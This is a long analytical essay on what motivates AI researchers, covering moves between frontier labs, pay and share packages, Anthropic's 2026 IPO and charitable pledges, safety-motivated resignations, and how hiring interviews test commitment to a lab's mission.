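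SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these ratios compare counts of people, they also depend on the size of each lab. When 1% of a lab with 4,000 engineers and 1% of a lab with 500 swap places, 40 people go one way and five the other, a ratio of eight to one even if both groups are equally willing to move. OpenAI was not eight times as big as Anthropic, so engineers probably did prefer Anthropic to some extent, though that preference is for the company as a whole, including its shares. Contracts also affect who moves, since some labs were using strict non-compete agreements to keep their researchers, as Fortune (2025) notes.

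Where researchers move has changed with the labs' fortunes. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. Meta was the destination for 24 of them, mostly in June and July 2025, but in 2026 the moves shifted towards OpenAI and Anthropic. The list leaves out researchers too little known to make the news, but it suggests that Meta's money was most effective during one short period.

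The departures from DeepMind fit the research on scientists' pay well. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish, so a lab that withdraws that freedom should expect to lose people unless it raises salaries. In 2025 DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers and made others harder to publish. One former engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Other current and former staff mentioned poor morale, cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

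### Shazeer, Jumper and Weng

Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. He had left Google once before to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google brought him back through a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that he personally made hundreds of millions from that deal. In his announcement of the move to OpenAI, which ITWeb quotes, he praised the company's "exceptional team" and didn't mention money.

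With that much money, Shazeer could have retired, so he passes the test of continuing to work once rich. But IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in the same month. Anyone who wanted a large block of its shares before a listing had good reason to join then.

The next day John Jumper announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, reports that in his farewell he thanked Hassabis for taking "a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate. He gave no reason for leaving. 听雨 (2026), in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, suggests both professional and financial reasons. Jumper had recently been working on AI for programming, where some at DeepMind feared that Google had no clear plan, and Anthropic was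 spending heavily on the life sciences. Anthropic had also not yet gone public, so anyone who joined could still get shares before a listing.

Lilian Weng's move in July is harder to explain by pay. She resigned from Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, saying she had been ill more often in seven months than at any other time in her life. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying the workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". Within two days, OpenAI confirmed she was returning to lead work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

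Weng's move to OpenAI looks more like attachment to the work than love of money, although nobody has published what OpenAI paid her or what she left behind. She gave up a founder's position and, when she could have rested, went straight to work on self-improving AI, the subject closest to Yudkowsky's old idea of a seed AI. She had published a long essay on it earlier that month. Critics could take the speed of the move as a sign that health was an excuse, but she had written that she wanted her next job to have clear duties and not to be a co-founder's.

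### China's bidding war

Chinese companies have also bid up researchers' pay. In spring 2026, pay packages for new computer-science doctorates from the best Chinese universities rose from 3 million yuan a year to 5 million, and a month later the most sought-after could get 7 million, or about $1 million. These figures come from a financial adviser who matches founders with investors, quoted in Huxiu's *FA眼中的AI人才战* (2026). He makes his living from this market and has no reason to play it down. Still, about 60 to 70 members of Seed, the AI research team at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did leave for other AI model companies in a year.

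Besides money, another explanation offered there is frustration with large companies. Senior researchers complain that these companies decide slowly and make research serve the group's commercial needs. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, reportedly left because of the group's plans. He was soon raising money for his own lab at a valuation of about $2 billion.

Advisers also describe a more cautious type, the core algorithm researcher who judges for himself whether a start-up's technology and business can succeed, and who is very hard to lure away. He might stay out of devotion to his research, or he might equally stay for the money, having calculated that the start-up's shares will be worthless.

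### Academics who said no

Some people refuse to work at the labs. Kevin Frazier and Bharat Chandar, academics at Texas and Stanford, explained why in an essay warning that expertise is draining from universities into a "Silicon Tower" (Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*). They think society will lose the people it needs to govern what the labs build. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, vowed in May 2026 never to work for a big technology company. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, quotes him as saying that most people on his old floor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had some idea of a future at Anthropic. Casper fears that such hopes narrow what they study.

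The people who refused these offers probably gave up a great deal of money, which shows that some experts value independence above a lab's pay. Their refusals are not evidence of wanting to build AGI, since all three stayed outside the companies trying to build it. In July, by contrast, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, minutes after receiving a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. He and several economists who joined labs that summer are only on leave from their universities, so they can return to secure posts and risk much less than someone who resigns.

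### Compute, colleagues and who gets there first

A rival's offer usually includes things that a devoted researcher would want even without a pay rise. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers say they care about computing power, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach.

Compute can matter more than salary to a researcher who wants results. Suppose each of her experiments needs 1,000 chips for a week. Her current lab can spare them once a quarter, while a rival promises them every two weeks, so moving would let her run 26 experiments a year instead of four. She might move even for the same pay. If the rival also doubles her salary, outsiders will assume she left for the money.

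Colleagues can influence people to stay or to leave. All three people in Beyer's OpenAI office in Zurich went to Meta together, and two AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper to Anthropic. Someone who stays out of loyalty to her friends would leave for the same reason if they left. When each person's choice depends on the others', three departures may reflect only one person's motives.

Researchers can sometimes have more influence at a small company. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, where he can set the whole research programme. Investors have since valued the company at $5.1 billion, so founding it may also make him richer than his other options would have.

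Some researchers told Axios that they expect AI to automate much of their own work and weaken their bargaining power. A researcher who thinks people will pay for her skills for only three more years may take the biggest offer now, even if she would have stayed put had she expected a thirty-year career. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, says that clients with plenty of shares often ask her what happens if their luck changes. According to a person who spoke to Axios, Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money, but some of them may be acting out of fear about their future earnings rather than greed.

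Beliefs about which lab will reach AGI first are the hardest to separate from financial motives. A singularitarian who wants to help build AGI should join the likely winner, whose shares are also the most likely to rise sharply. The moves to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are therefore what we would expect from researchers motivated by either devotion or greed.

Moves from a leading lab to one that is behind are more revealing about motives. When researchers left OpenAI for Meta in the summer of 2025, Meta's latest models had been disappointing and few observers expected it to build AGI first. Those who left for much higher pay probably put money ahead of the best chance of building AGI, unless they thought Meta's chips and their own talent would change the odds. Wired reported that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Verma had joined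 Meta directly from OpenAI, while Knight had worked at OpenAI earlier and joined Meta from xAI. If OpenAI paid them less than Meta did, they are among the few researchers known to have taken a higher-paying job and then given it up.

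## What do researchers do with their wealth, and who has given it up?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and by that evening nearly everyone who worked there was a millionaire on paper. About half the staff take part in a programme for giving shares to charity, and the founders have promised to give away most of theirs. But many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, so most of this giving hasn't happened yet. The people best known for risking or losing money over AGI are former employees, who stopped building it when they left.

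### What Anthropic's staff are worth

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion and beating the IPO record SpaceX had set in June, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff have a right to receive later. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell to $87.64 by the following Monday, and rose to around $105 a week after that.

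The usual figure for an employee's average stake is based on the stock options and restricted stock units listed in Anthropic's prospectus. The options cover 1.77 billion shares and let holders buy them at a price fixed earlier. The 1.03 billion restricted stock units turn into shares once holders meet certain conditions, such as working long enough. At $83 each, these come to $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

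That is a gross figure. Option holders must still pay an average of $2.91 a share, or about $5.2 billion in all, and everyone will owe tax. Such totals also normally include awards that people have not finished earning, and some of the options may belong to people who have left.

Most employees have much less than the average. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) cites a count of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) gives an estimate of 598, excluding the founders. If the higher number is right, this group holds at least $59.8 billion, over a quarter of the total. Cameron reports another estimate, that up to 2,800 employees, just over half the staff, have more than $10 million. The typical employee therefore probably has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.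 All these counts come from models, because Anthropic has not published what each person owns.

### Three ways of giving it away

Anthropic's charitable money comes through three channels. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of each. All three depend on the share price, so the values below are based on an assumed price of $83 a share.

| Channel | Approximate value | Who bears the cost | How binding it is |
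|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | All shareholders | Anthropic has handed over the shares, but to a company it owns |
| Employee programme | $20 billion from staff and $46 billion in matching shares | Staff, and all shareholders for the match | Staff have pledged the shares, but many can't yet transfer them |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | The seven founders | No legal force; the founders can withdraw it |

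Without the founders' pledge, the total is about $136 billion. Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025.

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the company. The fund can give to charities or pay groups of people directly. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or politics. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half from a set baseline. If the baseline is $83 a share, the first addition could come at about $124.50. The fund has no timetable for payouts.

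No ordinary researcher decided to give this money, but once the fund gives its shares away, a researcher with $10 million of Anthropic stock will in effect have contributed about $500,000. The fund is better evidence about the motives of the founders, who own nearly a tenth of the company and so bear more than $6 billion of the cost. The founders may also hope that the fund will make the public and politicians friendlier to a company that expects to disrupt many jobs.

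The employee programme depends on personal choices. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. At $83 a share, an employee who owns 100,000 shares and pledges 20,000 of them would commit $1.66 million.

- The longer-serving one gets a match of 60,000 shares, so charities receive 80,000 shares, worth $6.64 million.
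- The newer one gets a match of 20,000, so charities receive 40,000 shares, worth $3.32 million.

Each dollar that reaches a charity therefore costs the first donor 25 cents and the second 50 cents, before any tax relief. Someone who values a dollar for charity a third as much as a dollar for herself would give under the first match but not under the second, so early employees who pledge may be no more generous than newer ones who don't.

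Canelakes cites an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that Anthropic staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, at $95 a share, and that the company will add about $53 billion. That is 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the 3-for-1 match. The $23 billion is about 9% of all staff options and stock units at that price. If the half of staff who take part own half of the total, they have pledged about a sixth of their holdings. The proportion is lower if they own more than half, which is likely because early employees have both the largest holdings and the best match. These are large gifts, but the typical participant will still be rich afterwards.

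Some of the money may take years to reach a working charity. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. They can't take the money back, but American law doesn't require a minimum payout each year. The lack of a deadline suits donors who want time to choose carefully, but it suits them less well if they expect AGI within a few years and think their money could do more good before then.

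### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In its filing for the share sale, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Sataua notes that the founders could fulfil the pledges through private foundations or donor-advised funds as well as direct gifts, so they might still advise on where the money goes after giving it away.

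At the sale price, each founder had about $19.9 billion, so one who kept the promise in full would still have about $4 billion and wouldn't have to live differently. But they could have promised much less, and almost nobody would have criticised them.

Dario Amodei was also interested in giving before he was rich. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that when he and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, were doctoral students, they shared a car to an event and discussed which charities could do the most good. Kaplan joked in 2025, "We had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse." In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell about his donation for the previous year. The post is better evidence than Kaplan's story, which a friend could easily embellish, because Amodei wrote it more than a decade before Anthropic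 needed a good reputation.

Amodei set himself a harder standard in a January 2026 essay. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and wrote that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The founders have promised to give away their wealth, but they kept a majority of the shareholder vote.

Giving wealth away also doesn't prove that a researcher puts AGI first. Olson notes that Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism. Some effective altruists practise "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. A programmer who joined Anthropic for that reason came to earn money for her causes. She might care more about malaria or the suffering of farm animals than about building AGI, and by her own reasoning she should have worked for a bank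 if one had offered her more. The causes she gives her shares to would be better evidence of her motives than the number of shares she gives. Grants to AI safety research would suggest that she cares how AGI turns out, but if she funded mosquito nets instead, that would suggest she saw the job mainly as a way to fund other causes.

### OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's employees have been able to sell shares for longer. In October 2025 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. Late that year OpenAI let staff donate shares to charity, which some had wanted to do for years.

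Much less is public about what Altman and Greg Brockman have given. In 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Like the pledge by Anthropic's founders, it isn't legally binding. Altman's pledge can't cover OpenAI shares, because he has none. Brockman has a large stake in OpenAI, and at the Musk trial he defended keeping it.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is far larger than the 5% in Anthropic's fund, but it is little evidence of how generous OpenAI's employees are, because they did not donate it. An Anthropic employee who pledges 20,000 shares, by contrast, is giving up shares she could have kept.

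Selling shares isn't a sign of greed, either. An employee with nearly all her savings in one company would be prudent to sell some of her shares, however much she loved her work. An OpenAI employee who kept all her shares would look more devoted, but she could equally be betting that the company will soon build AGI and make its shareholders immensely rich.

### Do the newly rich keep working?

There are no figures yet on how many of Anthropic's newly rich staff have stayed. By December 5, 2026, the company had been public for only 16 days.

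Most of them could not have retired on what they had been allowed to sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. The rest is under a lockup, a temporary ban on selling after a company goes public. The lockup lasts up to 180 days, until May 17, 2027, but could end earlier, after first-quarter results. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some of their shares about halfway through.

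For an employee with $10 million of stock at the sale price, the first 10% was worth about $1 million before tax. That would pay off a mortgage in many places, but it wouldn't support a family in San Francisco for life. If she sells everything in May and the price holds, she could spend $300,000 a year before tax, or 3% of the original sum. She would then no longer need to work, whereas in November she still did.

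After May, many people will still have shares to earn, which gives them the same kind of financial reason to stay that some researchers had when Meta was bidding for them. Early employees who have earned and sold nearly all their shares will be the most informative group.

OpenAI's tender offers could have provided the same test earlier, but that would require matching how much each employee sold with how long they stayed, and no such figures are public. Some researchers do keep working after getting rich, such as Noam Shazeer, who moved to OpenAI after making hundreds of millions, but the few known cases don't show how common this is.

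### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. In a statement quoted by the New York Post (2024), he said he left because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly".

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, though he stood to lose about $1.7 million of stock, which he said was roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

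In May 2024, after journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never enforced it. Kokotajlo kept his stock. OpenAI's valuation was about $86 billion when he left and $500 billion by October 2025, so if he held on to the shares, they are probably worth several times what he had been ready to give up.

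His refusal was still a sacrifice even though it ended well, because he could not have counted on that when he decided. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would back down or that a court would side with him, his expected loss was $850,000 rather than the full $1.7 million. He also expected AGI soon, so he may have valued savings less. Even so, very few people would risk most of their family's money at those odds for the right to criticise a former employer.

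He used that right almost at once, helping to organise a public letter in June 2024. In it, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". He later founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that publishes forecasts of how AI will develop.

### Eight people who left

On October 5, 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 不懂经 (2026) retells them for Chinese readers in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. The eight left in different years, some because they feared losing control of the technology, some because they objected to military work, and some because they thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Most had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them.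 They had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on keeping smarter-than-human AI under human control. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He says OpenAI emphasized the benefits of AI and played down the worst risks, while Anthropic talked a great deal about the risks but told its staff it had to race because it had irresponsible competitors. Kokotajlo calls this kind of reasoning a moral debt. The companies gather power now and promise to do good with it later, and they can keep postponing the good as long as a rival is still racing.

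Jacob Coxon gave up money more clearly than the others. He was 27 and researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026, and resigned that September after a conversation about the company's research plans for the next year. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in his announcement, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

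Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that an Anthropic employee left before any of his shares vested, meaning before they became his to keep. New employees had to stay for six months, and he left after four. He told her, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

The size of his grant isn't public, but a hypothetical one illustrates how much he could have lost by leaving in September instead of November. If Anthropic had promised him $8 million of stock in equal parts over four years, he would have received $1 million after the first six months and forfeited the other $7 million by leaving in November. By leaving in September, he gave up the first million too, and gained only two fewer months of work he thought wrong and the chance to speak two months sooner. Staying until November would have brought him to within about two weeks of the share sale.

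Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic in the same sentence, and a public that believed him would think less of both, which weakens the suspicion that he profits when Anthropic looks bad. His post drew more than 115 million views, but he could have had that attention in November too.

Mills points out that most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably earned their stock by then. They gave up future pay, which can be a lot of money, but kept what they had. 不懂经 similarly argues, in discussing Kokotajlo, that nobody needs to turn these people into saints who gave up everything.

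They also lost things besides money. One person in the interviews compared leaving a lab to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him. A lab gives its staff computers, colleagues, early news of what the next model can do, and a sense of being where the future is decided. Coxon thought some people stay to cope with feeling powerless, because watching the next model train at least makes them feel involved. If he is right, a rich employee may keep working at a lab without caring much about AGI or the money.

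Coxon, who left Anthropic, was kinder about its staff than about the company. He said that the staff, who call themselves ants, argued openly about the company's direction and would quickly switch to duller, lower-status work if the mission needed it. His account is useful because he is a critic of the company. Still, most of the staff owned stock, so they could also gain financially from dull work that helped the company.

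### Giving up money and AGI together

Kokotajlo and Coxon both put something other than building AGI ahead of money. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon was leaving the industry. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, said he wanted to explore a degree in poetry.

We can't tell from a resignation like Coxon's how a researcher ranks AGI against money, because he loses both at once. The table shows whether each of four imaginary researchers would stay at a lab she considers dangerous, and whether she would turn down a trading firm's higher pay to work at a lab she considers safe. Each researcher will always sacrifice a lower priority for a higher one.

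| Her priorities, in order | Stays at the dangerous lab? | Picks the safe lab over the trading firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, AGI, money | No | Yes |
| Safety, money, AGI | No | No |
| AGI, safety, money | Yes | Yes |
| Money, AGI, safety | Yes, if it pays best | No |

The first two women resign from the dangerous lab on the same day and might write the same letter, so only their second choice distinguishes them. Most of the people who left in 2026 haven't faced that choice, because they don't think any frontier lab is safe. Wu came closest when he left OpenAI after six years for Anthropic, which had a reputation for more caution. The first woman would have done the same, but Anthropic also paid well, and its shares have since made many of its early employees rich.

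The first woman could still call herself a singularitarian in the activist sense, which includes wanting the singularity to go well. If she thinks her lab is likely to build AGI badly, leaving and warning people may be the best way for her to pursue that goal. On this reading, Kokotajlo passes the fifth test in the first section, because he was ready to forfeit shares in a dispute over how to build AGI. Nobody has offered him a very low salary to build it at a company he trusted, so we don't know whether he would have accepted one.

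Employees still at Anthropic could provide the missing evidence. From May 2027, an early employee who has earned all her shares will be free to give nearly everything away and keep building AGI for an ordinary salary.

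## How has the culture changed as the field grew rich?

In the 2000s, people who said they were trying to build a mind risked their reputations and earned little. By 2026, some applicants to Anthropic were paying for coaching before an interview about whether they cared more for the company's mission than for its share price. Saying that AGI matters more than money now helps people get a very well-paid job, so it reveals much less about what they want than it did in the 2000s.

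### How the words changed

Shane Legg told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the lunatic fringe, and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement used the terms "digital intelligence" and "human-level AI". By April 2018 the company was confident enough to build its charter around AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

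That definition is about jobs, whereas Yudkowsky had promised his readers "immortality and transhumanity". The Information later reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on an even more commercial definition. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors were entitled to.

The same thing happened to the word "superintelligence" a few years later. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in 2023, Ilya Sutskever named his company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. By autumn 2026 the word was in the title of a government document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) cites the accord in support of having outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

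The word "singularitarian" fell out of use. The Singularity Institute sold its name and its Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, so it had to rename itself MIRI. "Singularity" survives, as in Sam Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, but hardly anyone at a frontier lab describes themselves as a singularitarian. Critics probably use the word most, as part of the acronym TESCREAL, a list of ideologies they blame for the race to AGI.

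People who work for the same company have less need of a word like "Singularitarian" than a few hundred people on a mailing list, because the company's name already identifies them as a group. The word also embarrasses people who want to persuade governments and investors. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complains of "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" in warnings about AI. In 2024 he wrote that he disliked even the term "AGI" and preferred "powerful AI".

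He was less careful about his wording in private. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on a 2022 internal memo, in which he put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20% to 30%. He may therefore have changed his vocabulary more because his audience grew than because his beliefs changed. According to the same report, people at Anthropic treat it as obvious that AI will supersede humans. That opinion marked someone as a singularitarian in 2000 but is now quite ordinary at a frontier lab.

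### Three camps

People who expect superintelligence now argue mostly about how fast to build it, or whether to build it at all.

Accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible. Some call their view "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism that caught on online in 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known case for acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, and that allowing those deaths is a form of murder. This is close to Yudkowsky's old argument under Solidarity, that delay condemns people now alive to die of old age. Accelerationists also kept Nonsuppression, his rule against banning technologies out of fear, but mostly dropped his worry, already strong by 2001, about whether the machine would be friendly.

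Safety-minded builders want to build AGI carefully. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes "a middle way" between leaving the technology to authoritarian governments and building it recklessly fast. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so the old singularitarian anger at avoidable death is still present. He has also kept the singularitarians' activism. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what the builders do, so people who worry about AI have a reason to build it.

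He gave up Nonsuppression. In September 2026 he called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and in November he proposed laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process by which Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to reach the singularity.

The third camp wants to stop. On November 19, while Anthropic's founders were celebrating at the Nasdaq, more than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier, spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People in this camp, who now include Yudkowsky, still believe that superintelligence will determine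 what happens to humanity and that they have to act, but they no longer believe that anyone now building it will make it go well.

Anthropic answered that it remains true to its vision and wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

Holding some of these positions requires more sacrifice than holding others. An investor in AI companies who favours acceleration makes money if he gets his way. A lab employee who favours careful building can keep her salary and shares with a clear conscience, but a colleague who decides that the lab should stop has to quit or work against her own judgement. The builders may still be right, but some people will hold their view because it is comfortable, and outsiders can't tell them from those who reached it by argument.

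### How high pay dilutes a mission

When AGI work paid badly, an employer could infer something about an applicant's motives from her decision to apply. Now that frontier labs pay well, someone who accepts a job at one may love the work or may have no better offer, and the lab can't tell which from her acceptance alone.

Fast growth makes the problem worse. Zeki Data estimated that the number of researchers and engineers at Anthropic grew by 152% a year. At that rate, a team of 100 has 252 people a year later, and at least 152 of them, or 60%, are new. Newcomers can pick up a mission from their colleagues, but when most of their colleagues are also new, they will pick up much of their attitude from one another.

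In principle, a lab could restore the old filter by paying less. If it paid $200,000 a year below its rivals, only people who valued its mission, colleagues and computers at that much or more would join. But gifted researchers can ask for both satisfying work and high pay, so the lab would probably lose many of them to its competitors. A company that believes it must stay ahead of careless rivals can't easily accept that loss, so its mission gives it a reason to pay salaries that attract people who don't share the mission.

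### Amodei's worry about new hires

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Anthropic's recruits in 2026 were much more varied. 新智元 lists a former head of data-centre construction at Meta, the head of Microsoft's AI platform, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator and several economists. After the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy joined in May, people on X began posting mock announcements that Albert Einstein or a basketball star had joined too.

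On August 3, Axios reported, from a single unnamed source, that Amodei was worried that new employees were coming for the money and not the mission. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, was unsympathetic, pointing out that Anthropic paid some of the best salaries in the business and was preparing an enormous share sale, which he expected to put the mission at the mercy of Wall Street. 新智元 put the worry in quotation marks, as a warning Amodei had given inside the company. Axios was more cautious, reporting only that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

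Amodei's public statements fit the report. He spends up to 40% of his time on Anthropic's culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people* (2026) reports that the company avoids hiring certain kinds of people, even highly skilled ones. Amodei prefers people with small egos who work well in a team and care about the public good, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026).

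Amodei credits this policy with keeping people at the company. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026) relays his story of two employees who left and came back within two weeks, apologising. They may have returned for the culture, for the shares they had not yet earned, which were rising very quickly in value, or for both.

### "How would you feel if the stock went to zero?"

Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated to conduct it. Mills reported in August 2026 that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and that decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety choices that might reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script the interviews.

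Anthropic was using the interview before it grew rich. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company had one from the first day, and a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot describes early recruits facing it even for back-office jobs. One hiring manager texted a candidate that it was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The question about a falling share price seems to be newer. Two former employees told Mills that it wasn't asked in their time, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. An employer has little reason to ask it when the shares aren't yet worth much and nearly everyone it hires comes from the safety movement.

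When interviewers first ask such a question, candidates have to think, and some will reveal their real motives. The question becomes less useful once candidates know what the company wants to hear. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and 200 of them care more about the mission than about money.

| | Mission-minded applicants who pass | Other applicants who pass | Mission-minded share of those who pass |
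|---|---|---|---|
| Few know the right answer | 180 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 43% |
| Everyone knows it | 190 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 20% |

The question more than doubles the share of mission-minded people in the top row, but in the bottom row it leaves the share at 20%, the same as among the applicants.

Candidates have a strong financial reason to learn the answer. Bloomberg reported that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. Aline Lerner, who runs an interview-preparation company, told Bloomberg that the cost makes sense if a candidate's salary then rises by $200,000. At that rate, $4,000 of coaching pays for itself within a year, on average, if it raises the chance of getting such a job by two percentage points. Most of this coaching is presumably about engineering, but anyone can read about the stock question for free.

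The question can select for the wrong people. A writer on Blind said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. They added that "the interviewer didn't seem to like that answer." If candidates who admit they like money fail and those who hide it pass, the company will hire people who are just as greedy but less honest. A sincere altruist might struggle too, because someone who plans to give her shares to malaria charities ought to be upset if they become worthless.

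Mission-minded people can still give better answers than coached ones, especially when the interviewer asks follow-up questions. Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and what they did about it. A good story about a real sacrifice is harder to invent than an answer to the stock question, and it gives evidence of what candidates value from how they acted, rather than only from what they say.

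Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay with candidates, so it avoids rewarding those who bargain hardest, who may be the ones who care most about money. But the policy also keeps the company from finding out who would have bargained.

### Asking recruits to explain themselves to rivals

Amodei uses recruits' stated motives to influence other companies, even if he can't check them. In the second part of his essay on pacing AI, he writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When one accepts, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

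He has been doing this for years. Fore quotes him as saying at a 2024 conference that he told recruits to write a document listing their reasons and give it to the competitor. By the fifth time, he said, the competitor "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

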